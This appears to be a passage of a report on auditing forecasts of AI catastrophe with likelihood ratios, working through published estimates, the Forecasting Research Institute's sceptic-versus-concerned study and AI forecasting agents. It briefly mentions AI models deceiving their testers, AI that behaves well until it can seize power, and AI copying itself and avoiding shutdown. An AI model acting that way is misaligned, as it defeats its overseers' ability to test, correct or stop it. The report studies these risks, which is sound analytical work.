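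Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe are closer to the question about being evil. The people who make them are generally honest but can be mistaken, and because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, their mistakes aren't spread across a million wrong answers. The mistakes may even favour the dramatic answer, as MacAskill suspects they do when people consider the importance of their own time.

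Forecasts of dates can supply stronger evidence. If a method picks the decade in which AGI will arrive from ten equally likely decades, is right half the time, and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine, its answer multiplies the odds of the chosen decade by 9. If it is right 20 times in 21, the factor is 180 (both calculated here). Nobody has shown that any method of forecasting AGI is that reliable.

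Direct observation can supply evidence as strong as Xu says. Watching an AI system finish a task is overwhelming evidence that it can do the task, but much weaker evidence about how AI will affect civilisation.

### The limit set by false alarms

MacAskill's limit of 100 on the evidence for living at the most influential time came from a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100. A similar limit applies to any claim, because P(E | H) can't exceed 1:

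likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / P(E | not-H).

If 1 in 50 false claims would attract an equally persuasive case, then a persuasive case supplies a likelihood ratio of at most 50. The table, calculated for this report, shows how far a forecaster's probability can move within this limit.

| False claims with an equally persuasive case | Largest possible ratio | Highest posterior from 1 in 1,000 | Highest posterior from 1% |
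|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 5% | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 91% |

Karnofsky's forecast for 2100 passes this test easily. It implies a ratio of 8, so it requires only that fewer than 1 in 8 false claims of this kind attract a case as good as his. His stronger claim about the most important century implies a ratio of 176, which is much harder to defend because many clever people have argued at length for large claims that turned out to be false. Nobody has counted these cases, so the 1 in 50 is only an illustration.

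Experiments with AI chatbots suggest that persuasiveness alone is a poor sign of truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,092 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when they told it to argue against. The sizes of these shifts did not differ by a statistically significant amount, although a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies slightly higher than the arguments against them.

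Telling the standard model to use only accurate claims reduced the effect of its arguments for conspiracies by roughly two thirds, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. Checking the facts therefore lowers P(E | not-H), which raises the limit on the likelihood ratio.

Feedback also helps people distinguish accurate assistants from inaccurate ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had chatbots argue for answers to questions about science, logic and probability. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation relied on a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without feedback, participants relied on the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48% of the time, so being persuaded gave them essentially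 no evidence that the assistant was reliable.

These participants had a few minutes and no special expertise, whereas critics can spend years on a published report about AI. But critics get no feedback on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and many of the claims they need to check are about systems that don't exist yet. A forecaster can best raise the limit by pointing to something a false theory would probably have got wrong, such as a precise prediction that came true.

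Expert opinion has the same limit. Suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that AI researchers would give even odds of AGI by 2060 if it were centuries away. Then a survey with that result supplies a likelihood ratio of at most 4. Asking more researchers won't raise that limit if they all rely on the same mistaken idea.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that unanimity can weaken the evidence. Suppose that experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that something has misled the whole field into saying yes. If three experts all say yes, the likelihood ratio is 67, but it falls to 36 with ten experts and 13 with twenty (calculated here). Twenty independent experts would probably not all agree, so their unanimity suggests a shared error.

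Trends can supply little evidence about the future. Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled on schedule for six years. One person thinks the trend will continue until AI reaches human level in 2030, and another thinks it will stall in 2028. Both theories predicted the past six years equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, however closely the data fit the trend. The measurements are evidence only against theories that predicted something different by now. METR's measurements, for example, counted against the fastest scenario for 2025.

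### The chance that the reasoning is faulty

Toby Ord had written about the reliability of risk estimates long before *The Precipice*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which calculates the chance of a catastrophe really gives that chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The chance a reader wants is

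P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is also 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Flaws in published papers are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Journals retract papers only for the worst errors. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and copying.

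The same reasoning limits likelihood ratios. Suppose that an argument would be worth a ratio of L if it were sound, but has a probability f of containing a flaw nobody has noticed. Suppose also that a flawed argument would look just as convincing whether or not the claim was true. If a true claim is certain to attract such an argument, the ratio is

1 / (f + (1 − f) / L),

which is always less than 1/f. With a 1% chance of a flaw, an argument that would be worth 1,000 if sound is worth 91, and one that would be worth 10 million is worth just under 100. With a 10% chance of a flaw, which seems optimistic for an informal argument about an unprecedented technology, no single argument can be worth more than 10 (all calculated here). That is not quite enough to take Ord's imagined sceptic from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

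People who think the risk is tiny face the same problem. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Grilo's reasoning is flawed, and a 1% risk of extinction within ten years if it is, his estimate rises from 1 in 10 million back to about 1 in 100,000, where he started (this report's calculation).

Evidence E can lower the odds of a claim H by a factor of at most 1/P(E | H). Grilo cut another estimate, of the risk per year, to a tenth because humans have tight control of AI development. For that to be right, no more than 1 in 10 of the worlds headed for extinction could show such tight control today. That is plausible if extinction is a year away, but much less plausible if it is several decades away, because people could easily have control now and lose it later.

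### Why careful people get different ratios

A broad claim such as "AI causes a catastrophe" combines many scenarios, so its P(E | H) is an average over them, weighted by how probable each one is if the claim is true:

P(E | H) = sum of P(E | Hi) × P(Hi | H).

Suppose a catastrophe could come gradually, after a series of visible accidents, or suddenly, from AI that behaved well until it could seize power. A serious but limited AI accident happens. Anna and Ben agree that the chance of such an accident was 60% if a gradual catastrophe is coming, 5% if a sudden one is coming and 20% if neither is. They disagree only about which kind of catastrophe is more likely.

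| | Weight on gradual | Weight on sudden | P(accident given catastrophe) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 20% | 49% | 2.45 |
| Ben | 20% | 80% | 16% | 0.8 |

The accident makes Anna more worried and Ben slightly less worried, and neither of them has made a mistake. It also changes the weights they give the scenarios, so the same kind of event can count against a claim the first time and for it the second. Ben now puts 75% on the gradual scenario, so a second accident of the same kind would have a likelihood ratio of 2.3 for him and would make him more worried than he was at the start. This example assumes that accidents are independent within each scenario.

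Kass and Raftery note that these weights let an analyst include outside knowledge but are hard to choose when there isn't any. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) discusses alternatives, including using whichever scenario fits the evidence best. Here that gives a ratio of 3 (60% divided by 20%) for both Anna and Ben. This method avoids the argument about weights, but it overstates the support for broad claims because the scenario is chosen after the evidence is seen.

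Chugg and colleagues favour considering another measure, the e-value. It is like the payoff from a one-dollar bet against a hypothesis, with terms that give the bettor no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. This limits false alarms, because a true hypothesis has at most a 1 in 50 chance of producing an e-value of 50 or more. If the hypothesis covers several scenarios, the bet must not be profitable on average under any of them, so the scenarios don't need to be weighted. But a large e-value is evidence against one hypothesis and not necessarily for any particular rival. Calculating one also requires a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to observations, and most forecasts of AI catastrophe don't.

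People who agree which way each piece of evidence points can still differ enormously about its strength. In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) imagine a political scientist asking whether a country's elites helped an authoritarian leader into power or its institutions failed to stop him. Nine of twelve observations favour the elites theory, including a secret memo, and three favour the rival. The researcher gives each ordinary observation a ratio of 5 and the memo a ratio of 50, for a combined ratio of 156,250 in favour of the elites theory. A colleague who uses 1.5 and 2 instead gets about 15.

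López and colleagues suggest working from the counts alone. They take the elites theory to mean that more than half of all the evidence anyone could find favours it, and the rival to mean that half or less does. Giving every possible share equal weight produces a Bayes factor of 20.7. The factor falls to 2.7 if the rival is instead taken to mean that exactly half of the evidence favours each theory, which is the version of the rival that fits the counts best. Both calculations use the same observations and treat the elites theory the same way.

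The counts also depend on how people searched. If the available evidence is evenly split between favourable and unfavourable observations, an unbiased search has a 5% chance of finding exactly nine favourable observations out of twelve. If favourable evidence is twice as easy to find, the chance is 21%, and the largest likelihood ratio this result could supply falls from 19 to less than 5 (calculated here). Carlsmith admits that he mostly discusses AI risk with worried people, which is a reason to suspect a biased search. Sceptics who mostly talk to other sceptics have the same reason to suspect their own searches.

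## How can an implied ratio be checked against the evidence cited?

A reader can check an implied likelihood ratio by estimating the strength of each piece of evidence the forecaster cites, combining the estimates and comparing the result with the ratio. Most of the work is keeping track of the evidence, and most of the errors a reader finds are places where the forecaster failed to do this, for example by counting the same evidence twice.

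### The procedure

Suppose a forecaster, Clara, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in 2022 and now puts it at 50%. Her odds have gone from 1:49 to 1:1, so the implied ratio is 49. An audit of her estimate has six steps.

1. Fix the proposition. Both numbers must refer to the same outcome, the same cause and the same deadline. If Clara's 2% was for extinction alone, the audit stops here.
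2. List the evidence she cites, including anything that counts against the claim. Clara cites a survey of AI researchers, two companies' reports that their models deceived testers, an open letter from AI company staff, and a leading company's admission that it has no plan for controlling superintelligence.
3. Strike out whatever the prior already contains. Clara took her 2% from the survey, so the survey goes.
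4. Estimate how probable each remaining item would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false.
5. Combine the resulting ratios.
6. Compare the total with the implied ratio.

The table shows steps 4 and 5 with invented probabilities. Each row takes the rows above it as already known.

| Evidence | Probability if a catastrophe is coming | Probability if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
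| One company's model deceives its testers | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| A second company's model does the same | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Staff at AI companies call for slower development | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| A leading company admits it has no plan | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| All four | | | 5.4 |

A ratio of 5.4 takes Clara from 2% to about 10%, far short of 50%. The probabilities in the table are guesses, so the total is rough. An auditor who thought the first deception only 20% likely in a safe world would get 10.8, which is still far below 49. An audit this crude can show that a forecaster is off by a factor of 10, but not by a factor of 2.

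People with different priors can still agree on whether a ratio fits the evidence cited. The forum post *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation* gives a made-up example about whether minimum wages help low-skilled workers. Theoretical arguments count 3 to 1 against, a favourable empirical paper counts 1.2 to 1 in favour, and a survey of economists counts 5 to 1 in favour. These multiply to 2 to 1 in favour, which moves one person from 50% to 67% and another from 20% to 33%.

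A commenter objected that nobody can test such ratios, because nobody can observe how often economists would approve of a harmful policy. The reply was that a ratio is only a function of two probabilities, and people can score probabilities against outcomes. This works over many questions, because someone who repeatedly states a probability, sees new evidence and states a ratio will eventually learn whether her ratios are too high. Forecasters have no such series of AI catastrophes to practise on, so any evidence that a forecaster judges ratios well has to come from other subjects.

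### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying ratios is correct if each one measures what an item adds to the items before it. For two items, the exact rule is

P(E1 and E2 | H) / P(E1 and E2 | not-H) = [P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not-H)] × [P(E2 | E1, H) / P(E2 | E1, not-H)].

If the items are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, E1 drops out of the last bracket and each item's ratio can be estimated separately. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate how likely the second item is in each case, given the first. In Clara's table, the second company's report has a ratio of only 1.2, because two companies that train their models in similar ways would probably see similar behaviour whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

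Five items that would each have a ratio of 2 alone give a combined ratio of 32 if they are independent, but only about 4.1 if each one after the first multiplies the total by 1.2.

| Items counted | Total if independent | Total if they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.1 |

A prior of 10% rises to 78% with a ratio of 32, but only to 32% with a ratio of 4.1. A forecaster who lists five arguments with a common premise can therefore get the combined ratio wrong by a factor of eight even if they judge each argument correctly.

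Two pieces of evidence can also be stronger together than their separate ratios suggest. For example, evidence that an AI system would copy itself without permission may not be very alarming if the system can't do it, and the ability is less alarming in a system that never tries.

In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Zoellner groups overlapping arguments together. Zoellner treats most of the arguments rated as weak as versions of a single one, that AGI will be powerful and powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and counts them together as one bit of evidence, a ratio of 2. The prior is 13%, from a prediction market, and Zoellner says the extra bit raises it to 30%.

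One bit of evidence, a ratio of 2, raises a probability of 13% to 23%, not to the 30% in Zoellner's post. Reaching 30% takes a ratio of 2.9, or 1.5 bits (calculated here), so Zoellner's estimate of the risk is too high by Zoellner's own reasoning. Zoellner also admits that the bit counts as new evidence only if nobody betting in the market had ever heard that AGI might be dangerous. Bettors surely had, so the prior already includes most of that evidence, and 13% is closer to what the post's reasoning supports.

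### An audit of a published estimate

The blogger Liam Robins has published a much fuller list of factors. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) looks back at an estimate he made in 2025. He had gone through eleven claims that contradict the case for AI doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that AI won't try to conquer the universe, and given most of them a probability. These produced what he calls an "inside view" of about 37.5%. He thought this was far too high and adjusted it to 3.38% using three "Bayes factors".

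The odds fell from 0.6 to 0.035, which implies a ratio of about 1 to 17 (calculated here). The three factors from the 2025 post are listed below, with what each requires.

| Evidence | Robins's factor | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Past predictions of humanity's doom have failed | 0.75 | This record is three quarters as probable if AI doom is coming as if it isn't |
| Superforecasters think the risk is tiny | 0.2 | Their opinion is a fifth as probable if doom is coming |
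| AI developers and senior officials are carrying on | 0.6 | Their behaviour is three fifths as probable if doom is coming |

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. The factors multiply to 0.09, or about 1 to 11, not 1 to 17. The ratios differ because Robins multiplied his probability by 0.09, but a Bayes factor applies to odds. Multiplying the odds instead lowers the probability from 37.5% to 5.1%.

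Multiplying by 0.09 turns even an inside view of 100% into 9%, so no argument about AI could have brought Robins's final answer above 9%. One of his readers noticed this limit at the time. An earlier version of the post used the same factors to go from 30.63% to 2.76%, an implied ratio of about 1 to 16. Both versions used the same evidence, so they should have implied the same ratio.

Correcting the arithmetic leaves the question of whether the factors deserve their sizes.

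The implied ratio depends mostly on the superforecasters' opinion. Robins relied on a group with a median estimate of 0.12%, from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. But Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had recruited that group for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* because it was sceptical. People chosen because they doubt the risk will report a low risk whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so their starting estimate has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Robins could have used better evidence from the institute's 2022 tournament, which did not select sceptics. The median superforecaster there gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI this century.

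Even with the better figure, a factor of 0.2 is demanding. If superforecasters would certainly be unworried in a safe world, they would have to be worried in four out of five doomed worlds, possibly decades in advance. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Forecasters who reason this way would tend to be unworried in both kinds of world.

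That assumption also links the first two factors. If superforecasters are calm partly because past predictions of doom failed, then the 0.2 already includes the 0.75. Robins has since dropped the 0.75 for other reasons. He argues that nobody would be alive to observe a past extinction, so the lack of one is no evidence of safety, and that most historical prophets of doom are a poor comparison for AI researchers who warn about their own field. The first argument goes a little too far, because some of the failed predictions he had in mind were of mass famine or worldwide dictatorship, which would have left plenty of people to observe them.

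The third factor overlaps with the inside view. One of the eleven claims was that people would notice a dangerous AI and stop it, and Robins gave this 20% partly because AI companies have no "death wish". He then reduced the result by a further 40% because developers aren't suicidal and would shut the AI down if they expected to die. A careful auditor would remove most of that factor at step 3. Robins now calls the argument naive, since developers may see the danger and carry on because their competitors will. In that case their behaviour is almost as probable in a doomed world as in a safe one.

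Using only the superforecasters' factor gives an estimate of 11% if the factor stays at 0.2, or 23% if it is a more cautious 0.5 (both calculated here). Both estimates are several times the published 3.38%.

Robins reached a similar result by a different method. In 2026 he called the use of Bayes factors "completely wrong" and replaced it with a weighted average. He gave 40% weight to his own inside view, which was then 42.22%, and 60% to a new superforecaster median of 0.88%, for a result of 17.42%. He says that Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how to respond to people who disagree with you. It's true that the theorem doesn't supply the likelihoods, but a weighted average also requires judging how reliable the other people are. His 60% weight has the same effect here as a Bayes factor of about 1 to 3.5, which is not very different from the 1 to 5 he had given the superforecasters before.

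The new method also has a ceiling, at about 40.5%. This one is easier to defend, because someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the superforecasters have the right picture should not go much above 40% based on their own picture.

Forecasts from different years can also differ because the forecaster changed method, as happened in this revision. Going from 3.38% to 17.42% implies a ratio of 6 in favour of doom, but Robins's inside view rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%, a ratio of 1.2. He had become more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040, but also more hopeful that people would catch a dangerous AI in time. The remaining factor of 5 came from the change of method, as he says, and not from any event in the world.

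### Eight weeks of argument

The study that Robins drew on examined why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, whom Rosenberg and colleagues found through the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, all the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31.

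| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | × 1.2 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | × 0.75 |

The forecasts are for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The last column, calculated here, compares group medians, so it may not describe any one person. Even so, the change is small for so much work, and some of it wasn't a response to argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

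Members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor communication doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

At the end of the study, the odds implied by the two groups' medians still differed by a factor of 208. This factor combines a difference in priors with a difference in how the groups read the evidence, so it is not a likelihood ratio. The same medians would result if both groups had started from 1%, the concerned group thought the evidence favoured catastrophe by about 25 to 1, and the sceptics thought it favoured safety by about 8 to 1. They would also result if the groups had read all the evidence identically but started with prior odds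 that differed by a factor of 208.

Rosenberg and colleagues' account suggests that the two groups differed both in their priors and in how much they thought an argument could be worth. Their priors came from different reference classes. The sceptics began with a world that changes slowly, and the concerned group began with the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

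Most of the gap between the two groups disappears when the question changes. Both groups also estimated the probability of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including AI halving the human population or making people's lives miserable. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, a factor of only 1.6 in odds. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, some 400 years later than the concerned group did. Much of the factor of 208 therefore reflects disagreement about speed and about which outcomes are counted.

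The main question covered only extinction or a collapse that left either fewer than a million people alive or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI rules over a comfortable human population would not qualify. But one participant later recalled the question as being about literal extinction, and the notes accompanying the study's published data describe it the same way.

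### Ratios from conditional forecasts

The study did yield some real likelihood ratios. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk. For each one they gave the probability of catastrophe (U), the probability that the crux event would happen (C), and the probability of catastrophe if it did. Those numbers are enough to recover the strength of evidence the person expects C to provide:

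likelihood ratio = odds(U | C) / odds(U).

This is the usual division, with the advantage that the forecaster gives both probabilities at the same time and names the only piece of evidence that separates them. No other evidence can therefore contribute to the difference between the prior and the posterior.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the middle pair of participants, one from each group, learning the answer should shrink their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The second figure is an average over both possible answers, so it can't be converted into a likelihood ratio for either one. But Rosenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical crux for each group that is about as informative as the good ones participants found. The ratios in the last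 two columns are this report's own calculations.

| | Risk now | Chance of C | Risk if C happens | Risk if it doesn't | Ratio if C happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 1/5 | 1.3 |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 3.5 | 1/2.5 |

The same numbers give the likelihoods. The concerned participant must think C has a 5% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 25% chance if it isn't. The sceptic, whose crux is a different event, must think that event has a 67% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't.

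These ratios are larger than the ones in Clara's table but far below 208. A sceptic at 0.12% would need five independent surprises, each with a ratio of 3.5, to reach 20%, and the cruxes are not independent. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if METR finds signs of power-seeking, AI is also more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI systems unaided. The study didn't measure these correlations, so nobody knows how participants would respond to several cruxes at once.

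One of the most informative cruxes in each group was whether other members would change their minds. This is reasonable, because a colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. But if a forecaster's list includes both the colleague's change of mind and the discovery behind it, an auditor who has counted one should give the other much less weight.

Some cruxes would not change the forecasts of the people asked about them. The notes to the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data give the example of Eve, a sceptic who puts the risk at 3%. Her crux is whether AI-assisted cyberattacks become dominant and a security breach kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. She thinks this is 15% likely and would still put the risk at 3% if it happened, so the ratio is exactly 1 and she would not treat such an attack as evidence of higher risk. The data include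 every participant's conditional forecasts, so a reader can repeat the calculation for each of them.

### What a track record is worth

Another way to settle the dispute is to check which group's near-term forecasts were right. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Robins notes that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance.

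The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast counts against them only if a rival group gave the same result a higher probability. If AI experts had given it 10%, for example, the result would favour the experts over the superforecasters by 10 to 2.3, or about 4.3 to 1. This is a likelihood ratio, but it compares the hypothesis that the experts are better at forecasting AI with the hypothesis that the superforecasters are, rather than comparing catastrophe with safety.

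A ratio in favour of one group of forecasters has to be converted into a ratio for catastrophe. Suppose a reader starts out equally inclined to believe a group that puts the risk at 20% and a group that puts it at 0.12%, and so estimates it at about 10%. A ratio of 4.3 in favour of the first group raises its share of the reader's trust from 50% to 81%, and the reader's estimate of the risk to about 16%. That multiplies the odds of catastrophe by only 1.7. This calculation assumes that skill at predicting maths results carries over fully to predicting the end of civilisation. The less it carries over, the closer the ratio for catastrophe is to 1.

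Short-term AI developments often can't be used to judge which group of forecasters to trust about extinction, because the groups expected similar developments. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters frequently agreed about the short term while disagreeing about extinction.

Superforecasters have since become somewhat more worried. In the institute's survey of May and June 2026, their median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity was 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. Robins reports that these figures are higher than in earlier rounds. The 2.4% should not be compared with the sceptics' 0.12% as a ratio, because the respondents were different and killing a tenth of humanity is a much less extreme outcome than the study's existential catastrophe.

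### AI forecasters that show their working

Some AI systems now audit their own forecasts in this way. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) noticed that AI agents tend to collect news, discuss it in prose and then give a probability that isn't visibly connected to the discussion. Their system, AuditForecast, makes the agent first calculate a base probability from a quantitative model. For a question about a share price, the model might be a standard one of how much the price moves in a week. The agent then looks for relevant facts that the model leaves out and gives each a likelihood ratio, and the system multiplies the base odds by these ratios.

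Before assigning a ratio to a factor, the agent must confirm that the base probability doesn't already include it, and must merge or discard factors that share a cause. These two checks match steps 3 and 5 of Clara's audit.

Cao and colleagues tested this on 831 questions from prediction markets and another forecasting benchmark, with answers due in April and May 2026. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. On Polymarket questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.1342 with ordinary search and reasoning and 0.1225 with AuditForecast. The market's prices scored 0.1494.

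They also removed the checks one at a time. The score worsened from 0.0764 to 0.0817 without the check against the base probability, and to 0.0824 without the check for overlap. This comparison used only 37 events, so the exact sizes of these differences mean little, but both checks helped.

The most useful result for human auditors comes from a check that Cao and colleagues ran once the outcomes of some stock-price questions were known. They had another AI model grade the factors, and it rated 73% as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. When the size was wrong, the agent had overstated the factor much more often than it had understated it. It had also missed about a quarter of the relevant factors it could have found. Because the grader had the outcomes, it may have graded too harshly some factors that were sensible at the time, though this wouldn't obviously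 explain why the size errors were mostly overstatements.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, corrects for overlap in a cruder way. After each web search, an AI model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical they would be if it weren't. The two ratings, with a small constant added to each, give a likelihood ratio. Asking the model for the ratio directly worked worse, because its answers were inflated and often in the wrong direction. This is a good reason for a human auditor to write down both probabilities in step 4 instead of guessing their ratio.

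The system then "tempers" the evidence by raising the combined ratio to a power between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 treats the searches as independent, and an exponent of 0 ignores them. The most accurate version Murphy tested used an exponent of 0.35, which shrinks a product of 32 to 3.4 (calculated here), close to the 4.1 for five overlapping items. Some versions did best with 0.05 or even 0, meaning that their ratios were so unreliable that the system was more accurate when it mostly or completely ignored them.

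Murphy chose the exponent using the same 80 questions that measured the accuracy, so 0.35 is not a universal constant, and it would be a mistake to apply it to arguments about AI risk. The explicit calculation was also less accurate than a simpler method. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the best tempered version scored 65.7, while a model that used the same evidence but revised its own probability after each search scored 70.4. Itemising the evidence helped Cao and colleagues' system, AuditForecast, but hurt Murphy's. One likely reason is that AuditForecast starts from a properly modelled base probability and adds a few carefully chosen factors, while Murphy's version turns every search into a ratio.

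An estimate of AI catastrophe has no proper model behind its base rate and no past outcomes on which to tune an exponent. Someone checking the estimate can still use the finding that multiplying ratios together tends to give too large a result. If the cited evidence falls short of the implied ratio even when rated generously, the shortfall is probably real.

### Resolving a mismatch

Clara's evidence supports a ratio of 5.4, but her forecast requires a ratio of 49. If the audit is fair, there are three ways she can make the two ratios agree, and she can combine them.

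She can lower her posterior from 50% to about 10%, the value that follows from her prior of 2% and a ratio of 5.4. This is the natural choice if she trusts the 2% and arrived at the 50% by intuition.

She can raise her prior to about 16%, which the same evidence would bring to 50%. This may be justified, for example if she took the 2% from a survey without much thought and now finds the history of less intelligent species a better guide. But her reason can't rest on anything in her table, or she will count that evidence twice, and it can't simply be that starting at 16% gets her to 50%.

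Or Clara can name the missing evidence, which has to be worth a factor of 9. When Lewis pointed out the gap in MacAskill's estimate, MacAskill cited economic growth and how early we live in history. Clara then puts the new evidence through the same six steps. She may find that she has been relying on something she never wrote down, such as years of working with these systems. That can be real evidence, and she is entitled to use it, but other people can't inspect it. For them it counts only as testimony, and its strength depends on how often people with her experience feel equally alarmed when nothing is wrong.

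## Do people and AI systems update by as much as the evidence warrants?

People and AI systems usually do not update by the amount the evidence warrants. In laboratory tasks, where the experimenter knows the true likelihood ratio, people tend to treat weak evidence as stronger than it is and strong evidence as weaker. They also tend to give the prior too little weight. An implied ratio calculated from someone's prior and posterior includes these errors.

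### Chips, cards and basketball

The classic task uses two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with the reverse. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Suppose eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip favours the mostly red bag by 7 to 3, and each blue chip cancels one red. The four remaining red chips give a likelihood ratio of (7/3)^4, or about 30, so the chance that this is the mostly red bag is 97%. The psychologist Ward Edwards, who ran many such experiments in the 1960s, reported that people typically answered between 70% and 80%, which implies a likelihood ratio between 2.3 and 4.

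In a 1966 study, Lawrence Phillips and Edwards examined how this shortfall depends on the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, know of no earlier study that did so. They also cite a 2019 review by Daniel Benjamin, which covers 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers on tasks of this kind. It concludes that underreaction is "by far the dominant direction of bias". But hardly anyone had studied weak evidence. When these experiments showed people a single signal, its likelihood ratio was never below 1.5.

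Augenblick and colleagues did, using cards. They told 500 participants that a green deck had more spades than diamonds and a purple deck had more diamonds than spades, then showed them one card and asked which deck it came from. Varying the mix of suits varied the strength of the evidence. Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but not by the right amount. If S is the logarithm of the true ratio, the average participant acted as if it were

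0.88 × S^0.76.

The table, calculated from this formula, converts the result back into ratios.

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people acted on |
|---|---|
| 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 1.5 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 7.6 |

People switch from overreacting to underreacting at a ratio of about 1.8. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people can tell which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they shift their estimate of its strength towards a middling value. In line with this, the distortion was larger among people who had less practice at the task or said they were less certain of their answers.

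The pattern also appeared outside card games. Another 500 participants, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning before and after it scored. They overreacted to first-quarter baskets, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to late ones, which can decide the game.

People who forecast AI regularly see weak evidence, such as product launches and benchmark scores. Suppose someone reads twenty independent news items, each with a true likelihood ratio of 1.03. The combined ratio is about 1.8, but a reader who treats each item as having a ratio of 1.06 will arrive at about 3.2 (calculated here). The same reader would probably update too little on a single report with a true ratio of 20.

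Experiments with chips and cards also differ from forecasting because participants infer a hidden state rather than predict a future outcome. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that the same participants underreacted when inferring a hidden state and overreacted when revising forecasts, though both tasks used the same information. Surveys of economic forecasters also mostly show overreaction, and in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, Bastianello and Imas (2025) note that it is greater at longer horizons. A forecast for 2100 has a very long horizon, so Benjamin's conclusion is a poor reason to assume that AI forecasters underreact.

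### A neglected prior can look like strong evidence

People can also misjudge how much their prior should count. Since a 1980 paper by the economist David Grether, researchers have separated the two errors with a regression:

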